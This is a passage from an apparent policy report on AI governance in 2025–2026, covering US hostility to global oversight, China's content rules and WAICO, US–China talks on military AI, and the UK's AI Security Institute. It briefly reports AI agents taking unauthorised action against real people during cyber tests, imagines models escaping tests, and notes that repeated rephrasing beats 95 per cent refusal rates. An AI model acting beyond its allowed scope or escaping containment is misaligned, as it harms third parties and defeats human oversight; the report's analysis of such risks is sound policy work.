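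### A technological lead, industry influence or party politics

The reasons officials gave may be sincere but may not have caused the change. Scholars would first look at who gained from it. The most likely beneficiaries are the United States, as a country with a technological lead, American AI companies, and the Republican Party.

Drezner's theory predicts that a country whose technological lead makes shared limits burdensome will resist demanding rules under any president. Biden's record supports this, since his diplomats favoured voluntary texts and tried to keep companies out of the one treaty. But the lead cannot explain the timing, because American developers were ahead both in 2024, when the government supported the summits, and in 2025, when it stopped. It also doesn't explain the vocabulary, since a government that only wanted to avoid burdens could have kept signing declarations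 that impose none.

Industry influence explains some details well, such as the shorter review period in the June order, but it explains the US position at the UN much less well. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were going to the UN to ask for the oversight that Trump was attacking. They told the Security Council, at the same meeting where Kratsios spoke, that no single actor should dominate AI, and they urged governments to manage its risks together. If the companies had been dictating policy, the White House would probably have taken a position closer to theirs.

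The industry explanation can be reconciled with the laboratories' requests for international rules in two ways. The laboratories may have asked because they were confident of not getting any rules, so asking would improve their reputations without restricting them. Or companies other than the laboratories may have the influence. Chipmakers and investors lose more from a slowdown than a laboratory that already has a leading model, since a shared rule would also restrain that laboratory's competitors. The second possibility is more plausible, given Nvidia's success in lobbying for chip sales. But it only explains why the White House resists strict rules, not why it is hostile to international bodies that have no power to make them.

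Party politics fits the timing best. Months before Trump took office, the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. On his first day, Trump began withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The rejection of AI governance therefore looks like part of a general policy towards multilateral institutions, which concerns about AI alone would not explain.

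The change came from the president and his advisers more than from the Republican Party as a whole. All but one of the Republican senators present voted to strike out the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier safety bill by Fiefia, and the bill died there. Fiefia then unseated a Republican senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. A primary result has many causes, but this one suggests that Republican voters did not punish him for supporting AI rules. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, thought the White House and its allies stood alone on the issue, in contrast even to China's leader.

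The Mythos episode also suggests that Kratsios objects to who would be in charge of global AI governance. It made the administration take frontier risks more seriously, and within weeks officials were discussing reviews before release. Yet Kratsios was just as hostile to global governance in September 2026 as he had been a year earlier. If he had opposed it mainly because he thought the risks were small, new evidence of danger should have softened his position.

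### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The election has so far changed plans more than law because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027.

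The clearest change is to pre-emption. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would override weaker state rules but not stricter ones. The act would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Like the minimum standard in Alesina and colleagues' model, the floor would let Illinois keep its audits, but it would give companies less of the uniformity they want. Judges might also have to decide whether a state law that requires more audits but fewer incident reports is stricter than the federal one.

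More than two dozen other House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to respond when AI systems malfunction. Some Democrats want a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. This fits what Baumgartner and Jones expected, that committees would compete for an issue once it attracted public attention. House leaders of both parties also supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

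A federal statute would still be difficult to pass. Democrats are four votes short of the 60 that most Senate bills need to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take at least 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in the Senate, even with every Democrat in favour. State legislatures may act first. Democrats gained full control of six more states, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

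The elections had even less effect on American policy toward international AI governance. Congress can hold hearings and withhold money, but the president decides whether to negotiate a treaty or support a new UN body. American opposition to a global regulator will therefore probably last at least until Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind.

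## Why does China regulate at home, promote world institutions and deal directly with Washington?

China's official statements support the kind of global AI governance that the United States rejects. Yet nearly every rule that binds a Chinese developer comes from China's own ministries, and Beijing has dealt directly with Washington on the most serious risks. The domestic rules mostly control the content AI systems show the Chinese public and do little about the dangers that would give other countries a reason to want China to regulate AI.

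### Registration, testing and labels

China began regulating algorithms before ChatGPT was released. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion and tell the Cyberspace Administration of China how the algorithms work. In January 2023, new rules extended this requirement to "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and similar media.

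The Interim Measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. They apply to chatbots, image generators and other services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent output that endangers national security or conflicts with "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could, must also undergo a security assessment and register. The regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

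Technical standards determine what a developer has to test. The 2024 version of the main standard, since replaced by a national one, listed 31 risks. Eight concerned political and related content, nine concerned discrimination, and most of the rest dealt with commercial misconduct or individual rights. Developers had to ask the model at least 1,000 questions and get acceptable answers to 90 per cent of them. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but could refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer, so a developer couldn't pass by making it refuse everything.

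These pass marks make some sense for content, because one offensive answer does limited damage, but they would be far too low for requests about weapons. If a model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 phrasings of a request has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer.

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata, and platforms have had to check uploads for the metadata label. The labels help people recognise fake videos but don't make the models that produce them less capable.

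| Instrument | Date | Legal force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules | March 2022 | Binding | Public opinion, treatment of users and workers |
| Deep synthesis rules | January 2023 | Binding | Deception and illegal content |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Binding | Content, training data, privacy |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Binding | Deception |
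| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | Advisory | Many risks, including weapons and loss of control |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | January 2026 | Binding law, but its AI article is general | Development and safety of AI |

China addresses frontier risks most clearly in the Safety Governance Framework, an advisory document from its cybersecurity standards committee. The second edition warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that people could lose control of advanced systems. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. The Cybersecurity Law amendment put an article on AI into a national statute. The article promises state support for research and computing infrastructure and calls for better ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety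 supervision, but it sets no tests or capability thresholds for developers.

The Interim Measures have two gaps that matter especially for frontier AI. They exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, which leaves out dangerous models still inside a laboratory. They also do not cover developers that publish a model's parameters for people abroad to download. Most of the protection goes to Chinese users, and much of the remaining risk falls on foreigners.

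The registration system could still be useful for frontier safety. Officials can already use it to hold back a public service, and they could add tests of whether a model helps with pathogens or cyberattacks without waiting for the legislature. At the opening of the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping promised better laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe and controllable, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This promise is compatible with such tests but does not commit China to them.

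### From an initiative to an organisation

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It called for human control of AI and risk-based testing, and supported UN discussions on establishing an international institution to govern AI. It also stressed sovereignty and every country's right to develop AI, and opposed "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures", a clear reference to American export controls.

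In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The plan combined safety measures, such as risk testing and sharing information about threats, with computing infrastructure, open-source software and training for developing countries. Neither the plan nor the proposal was binding on China.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that 29 states signed the organisation's founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with the UN secretary-general present. The signatories included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more states signed two weeks later: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.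 China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November, according to a Xinhua report from that day.

Most signatories to the WAICO agreement have not yet ratified it. China's legislature did so on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported, in a one-sentence decision with no reservations. The foreign ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that it would work to turn WAICO into a functioning organisation. In November, WAICO had a treaty and a host city but was not yet operating.

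WAICO's planned powers are modest. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European standards office in China, describes a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. The Council could do useful work on all of these without inspecting data centres or delaying models.

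WAICO is also separate from the UN, although *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) emphasises that it follows the purposes of the UN Charter. António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance gave it some legitimacy but no UN authority.

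### What the mapping study found

The most systematic work on WAICO's place among other bodies is a study by Guey and colleagues from June 2026, a month before the signing. It scored each principle from 0 to 1 and weighed each text's emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness against its emphasis on rights and safety. The proposed WAICO came out at +2, the UN's panel and dialogue at 0, the Council of Europe's convention at −1.5 and the EU's AI Act at −2. A second scale measured breadth of membership, from a small club to a body open to every state. Guey and colleagues found that only WAICO and Xi's 2023 initiative combined universal membership with a clear leaning towards sovereignty and development. The African Union's strategy leaned the same way but had a regional membership, and UN bodies were open to every state but also anchored in human rights.

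The scoring skews the map somewhat towards development because it adds three principles and subtracts two. A text that fully emphasised all five would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics scores +1 even though it is founded on human rights. WAICO's +2 could come from a text that fully emphasised safety as well as sovereignty, development and openness. The index measures relative emphasis, so a high score is not evidence that a body neglects safety.

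The study also made three predictions that the signing allows outsiders to check:

- WAICO's members would mostly be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies.
- The founding arrangements would set no political or values-based condition for joining.
- Few members would also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, whose founders defined it around human rights and democratic values.

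The known signatories range from Laos to Cameroon, and public reports name no large advanced economy among them, which supports the first prediction. China describes the body as open to all sovereign states, which is consistent with the second. Brazil is an exception to the third because it joined the Global Partnership in 2020, but one overlap does not refute a prediction that there would be few. These predictions were fairly safe, because reports about which countries China had invited were already circulating when the study appeared.

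WAICO has developed since the study gave the proposal 1, the joint lowest score, on its five-point scale of organisational development. With a signed charter, a planned secretariat and a defined membership, it would now score 3, even though its budget and voting rules are not yet known. Those will be better evidence of Chinese influence than the founding principles are. A Council in which China has one vote among 38 would be quite different from one that depends on China for most of its money.

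### What would China have to give up?

One explanation of China's proposals is that its leaders want shared safety rules. The warnings about weapons and loss of control in Chinese documents are specific enough to take seriously, and China, like the United States, is exposed to accidents abroad. But a government that wanted binding safety rules would probably offer some restraint of its own, such as requiring dangerous-capability tests before release, admitting outside evaluators to its laboratories, or proposing that WAICO inspect members' largest training runs. China's international proposals include none of these. Their emphasis on sovereignty would give China grounds to refuse inspections.

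China did not sign the September 2026 call for control, although the call asked governments only to explore a new institution. It may have feared that restraint would leave it further behind the United States, which did not sign either. That is an understandable reason for caution, but it means China did not want safety rules enough to move first.

China's desire for influence among developing countries explains WAICO better. Xi presented the organization as a response to the call of the "Global South", and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or seven or eight a year for each of the roughly 130 countries in the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. China can easily afford this. Xinhua put the value of its core AI industries at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $175 billion) in 2025.

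Common technical standards could matter more. If members adopt standards based on Chinese practice, Chinese suppliers will have less to change when they sell abroad, and their rivals may have more to change. Caixin Global (2026) interprets the organisation as part of an ambition to lead on global AI standards and infrastructure. On this explanation, China's obligations, such as hosting the body and training officials, are real but cost little, and they bring it customers and goodwill.

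WAICO can benefit its members even if China uses it to gain influence. A health ministry in Togo, for example, might gain a lot from a free model and a few trained engineers. Members can also use China for their own purposes. Kazakhstan's president said at the conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution, and Brazil has long complained that a few companies control AI. Both countries can accept China's help and still buy American chips if Washington allows it.

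The remaining explanation is that China is responding to American chip controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis from a Chinese open-source research institute that presents WAICO as the open alternative to an American system of export controls and exclusive groups. Xi announced the 2023 initiative the day after Washington tightened its chip rules, which suggests a link, but officials must have drafted it earlier. China's ambition to write AI rules is also older than the controls. Guey and colleagues cite research from 2021 that documented it.

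WAICO also has no power over American export licences. It could weaken the export controls indirectly if more countries adopted Chinese open-source models and, in time, Chinese chips, but none of its known functions would oblige Chinese companies to keep publishing their models. The controls therefore explain China's language about monopolies and open access well, but a desire for influence better explains why China wants a standing organisation with a Council and a Secretariat. A desire for shared safety rules explains WAICO least well, though it explains more of China's talks with the United States.

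### Two governments, two texts

China was already pursuing its multilateral and bilateral aims together when the talks began, before Trump's return to office. In Geneva in May 2024, Chinese and American officials from foreign, technology and security agencies held their first formal dialogue on AI risks. According to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), China used the meeting to call the UN the main channel for AI governance and to protest against American restrictions.

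That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was one narrow sentence with no means of verification, but both governments put it in writing. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the White House published it and an official Chinese summary echoed it.

After the September 2026 summit in Washington, by contrast, the governments announced their dialogue and incident line in separate texts that did not quite match. The White House said that both leaders had accepted the term "super intelligence", which China's statement did not use. This difference matters little for safety, but the two governments have no common document to consult if they later disagree about what they promised. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the Chinese statement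 as a single page with few details.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | The same point, in an official summary |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November; incident channel | "AI Dialogue" in November; incident mechanism |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in all major military decisions (television interview) | AI should remain under human control; no stated military limits |

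The agreement also didn't restrain either country's AI industry. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year, perhaps two, and said he was "not looking to open it up". A leader who believes he is that far ahead has little reason to accept joint limits, but he might still want a warning if a Chinese system goes wrong.

An incident line is useful only if people answer it and both sides share an idea of when to call. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. An escaped Chinese model that attacked an American hospital would presumably qualify. It is much less clear whether Washington would have to report a model that escaped from a test and was caught within an hour. Such a report would reveal something about American capabilities and security failures.

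The annex to the 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow specified the cable route, the teleprinters and the exchange of encoding equipment. Such equipment does not guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

On 10 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had agreed to set up the line and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump's trip to Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Sharing test methods would be more useful than another declaration, because each country could improve its own checks without showing the other its models. But in mid-November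 the line still had no publicly named staff or alert procedure, and by early December neither government seems to have announced that it was working.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi reached their understanding on military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent made it public the next day on CNBC, saying that no major operation should begin without a person involved. He added that the understanding would not affect the race for AI supremacy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

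The Chinese account was vaguer. In a version quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the 2024 nuclear pledge but less well documented. If China broke the terms Bessent described, it could say it had never agreed to them.

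The meaning of involvement is also unclear. If a commander approves a drone attack on 200 targets and software then chooses each target, a person was involved in the operation but not in any of the choices. The American government has not explained whether one approval would be enough, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has described how anyone would monitor compliance.

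A rule requiring separate approval for each strike would have more effect, but it would be harder to follow in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their opponents. He warned that commanders on either side could come to rely on the machine's recommendations under pressure. Someone with four seconds to approve a strike is technically in control but has little time to judge it. Rules about how much time a person must have and what evidence they must see would be more informative than a general promise of human involvement.

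Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, scheduled for 14 and 15 December 2026. As of early December the summit had not taken place, so it had not produced a text on military AI or a working incident line.

### Why rivals may prefer to deal alone

China and the United States, the two governments that can regulate frontier developers at the source, can make a deal without getting 190 others to agree or giving smaller countries anything in return for their votes. Intelligence agencies are also more likely to share a sensitive warning with one counterpart than with a large organisation that might leak it.

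Two countries can also punish broken promises more precisely than a large group can. In the earlier worked example, both countries gained from a deal at 16 and 8, but either could gain 2 points by cheating once. If country 2 cheated and country 1 then went back to its old rules, country 2 would lose 1.6 points in every later round, so after two of those rounds it would be worse off than if it had complied. In a group of thirty, a country that relaxed its rules to punish one cheat would also expose the other 28. The threat only works if the countries can detect cheating and expect to keep dealing with each other, which is a good reason for regular meetings. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing told CBS News that working-level contacts could make stability between China and the United States more durable.

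So far, though, Washington and Beijing have only agreed to talk and warn each other. They have not accepted even the small amount of extra strictness in that example. Talking and warning take little effort and help guard against one danger, that either government mistakes an accident for an attack. That could help a great deal in a crisis, even if the two agree on nothing else.

Other countries get this protection only indirectly. If the incident line helps to prevent a war, Kenya and Norway benefit without having signed anything. But neither Beijing nor Washington has promised to pass alerts on, so a bank in Jakarta might hear about an escaped American model only after being attacked. Nor has either government promised to limit the models it exports, pay for damage abroad, or let anyone outside the talks check what it reports. Membership of WAICO does not change this, since the organisation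 has no announced role in the incident line. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", two months before China, the host, agreed to bilateral talks with the United States on AI's risks.

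## What choices do the United Kingdom and other middle-sized powers have?

Guterres's warning applies to rich countries as well as poor ones. Britain, Japan, South Korea, India and Canada have large economies and strong researchers, but most of the frontier models their citizens use come from American or Chinese companies. These five governments can set terms for selling those models, but a developer that dislikes a country's terms can launch late there or not at all.

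Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind is based in London. A British statute could directly cover the work its staff do there, although Google could move some of that work elsewhere.

### How much is a small market worth?

A government's bargaining power over a foreign developer depends on what the developer would lose by leaving. Britain produces roughly 3.4 per cent of the world's output, and the EU about 18 per cent. Suppose a hypothetical developer makes a profit of $20 billion a year before compliance costs, spread around the world in proportion to output. It would make about $680 million in Britain and $3.6 billion in the EU. If a new rule in either market cost it $1 billion a year, it would comply in the EU but leave Britain.

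The result changes if Britain asks for something the developer already does. A company that has evaluated a model for the EU might spend another $10 million to meet Britain's requirements, and it would not give up $680 million to avoid that expense. Britain can therefore require a lot of developers where the EU or California already requires the same things, but much less on its own.

Middle-sized powers could also act together. The five countries produce about 14 per cent of world output between them, so a shared rule would put about $2.8 billion of the developer's profit at stake. But they would first have to agree on the rule, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal with the developer. Output is only a rough guide to profit. India, for example, has a great many users, but those on free versions bring in little revenue.

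### From Bletchley to Paris

British governments have tried to gain influence by bringing other governments together. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that a House of Lords committee proposed a global summit on AI ethics in 2018, and that Rishi Sunak's government held its summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023. Sunak invited China despite opposition within his own party, because his team thought an agreement would mean far less without Beijing. He was more cautious at home, saying shortly before the summit that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate" and asking how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not fully understand.

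In February 2025, under Keir Starmer, Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Officials said the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. They denied that Britain was following the United States, which also refused to sign.

The text set no limits on anything, so their criticism of it was fair. But vagueness is a weak reason to reject a declaration that imposes no obligations, and ministers also had reasons to stay close to Washington. That same month they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ritchie and colleagues think this may have been an attempt to match the language of Britain's allies, since the institute's basic aims did not change.

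### The promised bill

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Ministers first planned a narrow bill that would have turned companies' voluntary agreements to submit models for government testing into a legal duty, according to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025). Nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had made such agreements in November 2023. A year later Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate within the next year.

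Jackson reported that by February 2025 Labour sources had told The Guardian that ministers had delayed the bill to please the Trump administration. In June the government replaced it with a plan for a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare* attributes the change to a wish to align with American policy and avoid discouraging investment. The broader plan tied frontier safety to a bitter dispute between AI companies and musicians, which made a quick law less likely.

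No bill followed. *The upcoming King’s Speech*, a March 2026 opinion article in Computer Weekly, complained that the government had not even held a consultation in the 20 months since its first promise to Parliament. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has not introduced a bill either.

American pressure is probably only part of the explanation. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers already feared losing foreign investment in July 2024, months before Trump's re-election, when they left a firm commitment out of their first legislative programme. Voters do not seem to have been the obstacle. Mediafax cites a survey in which 88 per cent of Britons said the government should be able to stop the use of an AI product that poses serious risks.

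In the meantime, existing regulators handle AI in their own fields. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes this as a "context-based" approach that focuses on how people use AI. A medicines regulator can judge a diagnostic tool this way, but no regulator is responsible for checking whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a pathogen.

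### What happened to voluntary testing

Without a statute, Britain depends on AISI's agreements with developers to learn what new models can do. The institute has more money than its peers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its government funding at £360 million. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's annual budget.

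Developers have cooperated partly because AISI's tests are useful to them. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the institute worked as quickly as a technology start-up. When Anthropic withheld its original Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test it, The Star reports.

On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. The institute had never before missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the news led to fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier AI.

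Anthropic at first gave no reason. It later said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

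The White House then intervened. Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models on 22 September, and American officials asked both companies not to share them with AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a senior US official justified the request by saying "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. It is unclear whether officials had made a similar request about Mythos 5.1.

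Trump's June executive order had already envisaged that the American government would preview new models before any "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* from RUSI, a London defence think tank. The EU's larger market did not guarantee it access to the newest model either. In September, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

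Washington had some reason to limit the number of testers. AISI disclosed that, during one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Each extra test site also adds another place where a model could escape or leak. But American developers had similar accidents, so these risks are a better argument for making test sites safer everywhere than for excluding Britain.

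By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The government said this followed work with developers and the US government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). This suggests that Britain needed US agreement. The interruption was short, but early tests are most useful while a developer can still change a model before release, so even a few weeks' delay can greatly reduce their value.

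### Parliament asks for a law

On 14 September 2026, between the two disputes over access, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the committee wanted the bill to match the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights.

A Labour MP, Alex Sobel, went further and introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines the technology by its ability to seriously damage British security by neutralising or evading the authorities. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict the resources developers need to build such systems. It was due for a second reading on 13 November, but it did not have the government's support, and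 such bills rarely become law without it.

Ministers have since made several announcements, but none creates a duty for frontier developers. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would consider changing its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, replied that there was no new regulatory power or timetable, as IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported. She added that only victims might have to report incidents. In that case, a hospital would have to report an attack by an AI agent, but the company that built the agent would not.

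On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact", and announced a new cabinet committee on AI. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. The announcement mentions £500 million for testing, cyber defence and the protection of public services, but no bill on frontier developers.

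AISI had written to Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable models, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In a comparatively modest domestic response, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluations. AISI planned to publish draft standards before the G20's December meeting in Miami, but they will be voluntary, the business site Inc. Russia reports.

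The G20 has the right members for a serious agreement because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus, and Trump has rejected international guardrails. Burnham himself said that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027.

### Two arguments for a British statute

Two groups of researchers have argued that a British law could be effective despite Britain's small market, but they disagree about how much influence Britain could have over companies abroad.

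Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) point out in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* that most of the companies such a law would regulate are foreign. They want Britain to legislate early, while few countries have frontier AI laws, so that others can use its law as a model. Foreign companies might then adopt British practices more widely, which they call a "London Effect". To avoid overreach, Britain would rely on credible safety assurances from foreign regulators where it could and keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency.

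One proposal is to apply the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. This would reach further than a rule based on sales, which would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations. A harmful-effects rule might have covered it, but could be hard to enforce. If the US government told an American company to keep a model from foreigners and the UK government told it to hand the model over for testing, the company would almost certainly obey the US government.

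Relying on foreign regulators has also become harder since 2024. The US test for covered models is classified, so Britain might receive an American assurance it cannot judge. This approach would work better with the EU, because the Commission has legal powers to obtain the evidence.

Ritchie and colleagues think a Brussels Effect is more likely than a London Effect, because the EU's market is larger. If Britain imposed requirements that companies did not already meet, some might leave. They therefore recommend building on what companies already do under the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the EU's duties for the most powerful models. The law would have three general requirements:

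- Developers must not impose intolerable risks on society.
- They must protect their models against theft.
- They must give relevant information to regulators, users and companies that build on their models.

A specialist regulator would enforce these principles and adapt the details as AI changed. The law could cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or those within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. The second threshold would rise as companies trained larger models, so the law could stop covering a dangerous model merely because a rival had trained a much bigger one. This is one reason to add tests of capability, as they suggest.

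The example of the $680 million market supports Ritchie and colleagues' approach. A law that mostly repeats existing duties gives companies little reason to leave, but it would still stop a company that sells in Britain from dropping its voluntary promises. However, Britain would rarely be stricter than other jurisdictions, even when AISI found a danger that they had missed. Caputo and colleagues' emergency power could cover those cases if Britain used it rarely.

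If AISI became the regulator, developers might share less with it. Caputo and colleagues propose making it an arm's-length body that concentrates on research, but they do not settle who should enforce the law. They also propose that the government offer free evaluations and safety certificates to developers of open-weight models, who otherwise have little reason to take part.

### Would frontier rules slow growth?

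The main objection to such a law is that strict rules on developers could drive away investment in data centres and laboratories and delay tools that hospitals and businesses want to use. Starmer's government wanted the fastest sustained growth in the G7 and had promised not to raise taxes on working people, so it hoped that AI would make public services cheaper. The Tony Blair Institute had estimated that these savings could reach £40 billion a year.

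Ritchie and colleagues reply that this is a reason for light, effective rules rather than none. They also argue that most of AI's economic value will come from its use. Competition between developers keeps prices down, so the businesses and people who use the models may capture most of the benefit. Britain would then gain more from helping banks and hospitals adopt AI than from accommodating developers. They add that an accident could harm the industry more than regulation would. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, damaged public trust in nuclear power.

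This addresses the worry about investment better than the worry about access, because users gain nothing from a model that a developer has withheld. But the likely loss from a short delay is limited. Jackson cites a Microsoft report which found that a five-year delay in AI's spread through the British economy could cost more than £150 billion. At that rate, a two-month delay would cost about £5 billion. Even that estimate is too high for a delay to one new model, because people could keep using older models and rival ones. Microsoft also sells AI, so it has an interest in rapid adoption.

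### What Japan, South Korea, India and Canada chose

South Korea chose binding national law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce risks, and large foreign providers to name a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small would not make a frontier developer leave South Korea or change a model.

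Japan's 2025 act makes promoting AI a national aim, calls for companies to cooperate, and lets the government investigate serious cases and give advice. This gives officials a legal basis for asking questions, but the act has no fines, so a developer that refuses to answer risks mainly its reputation.

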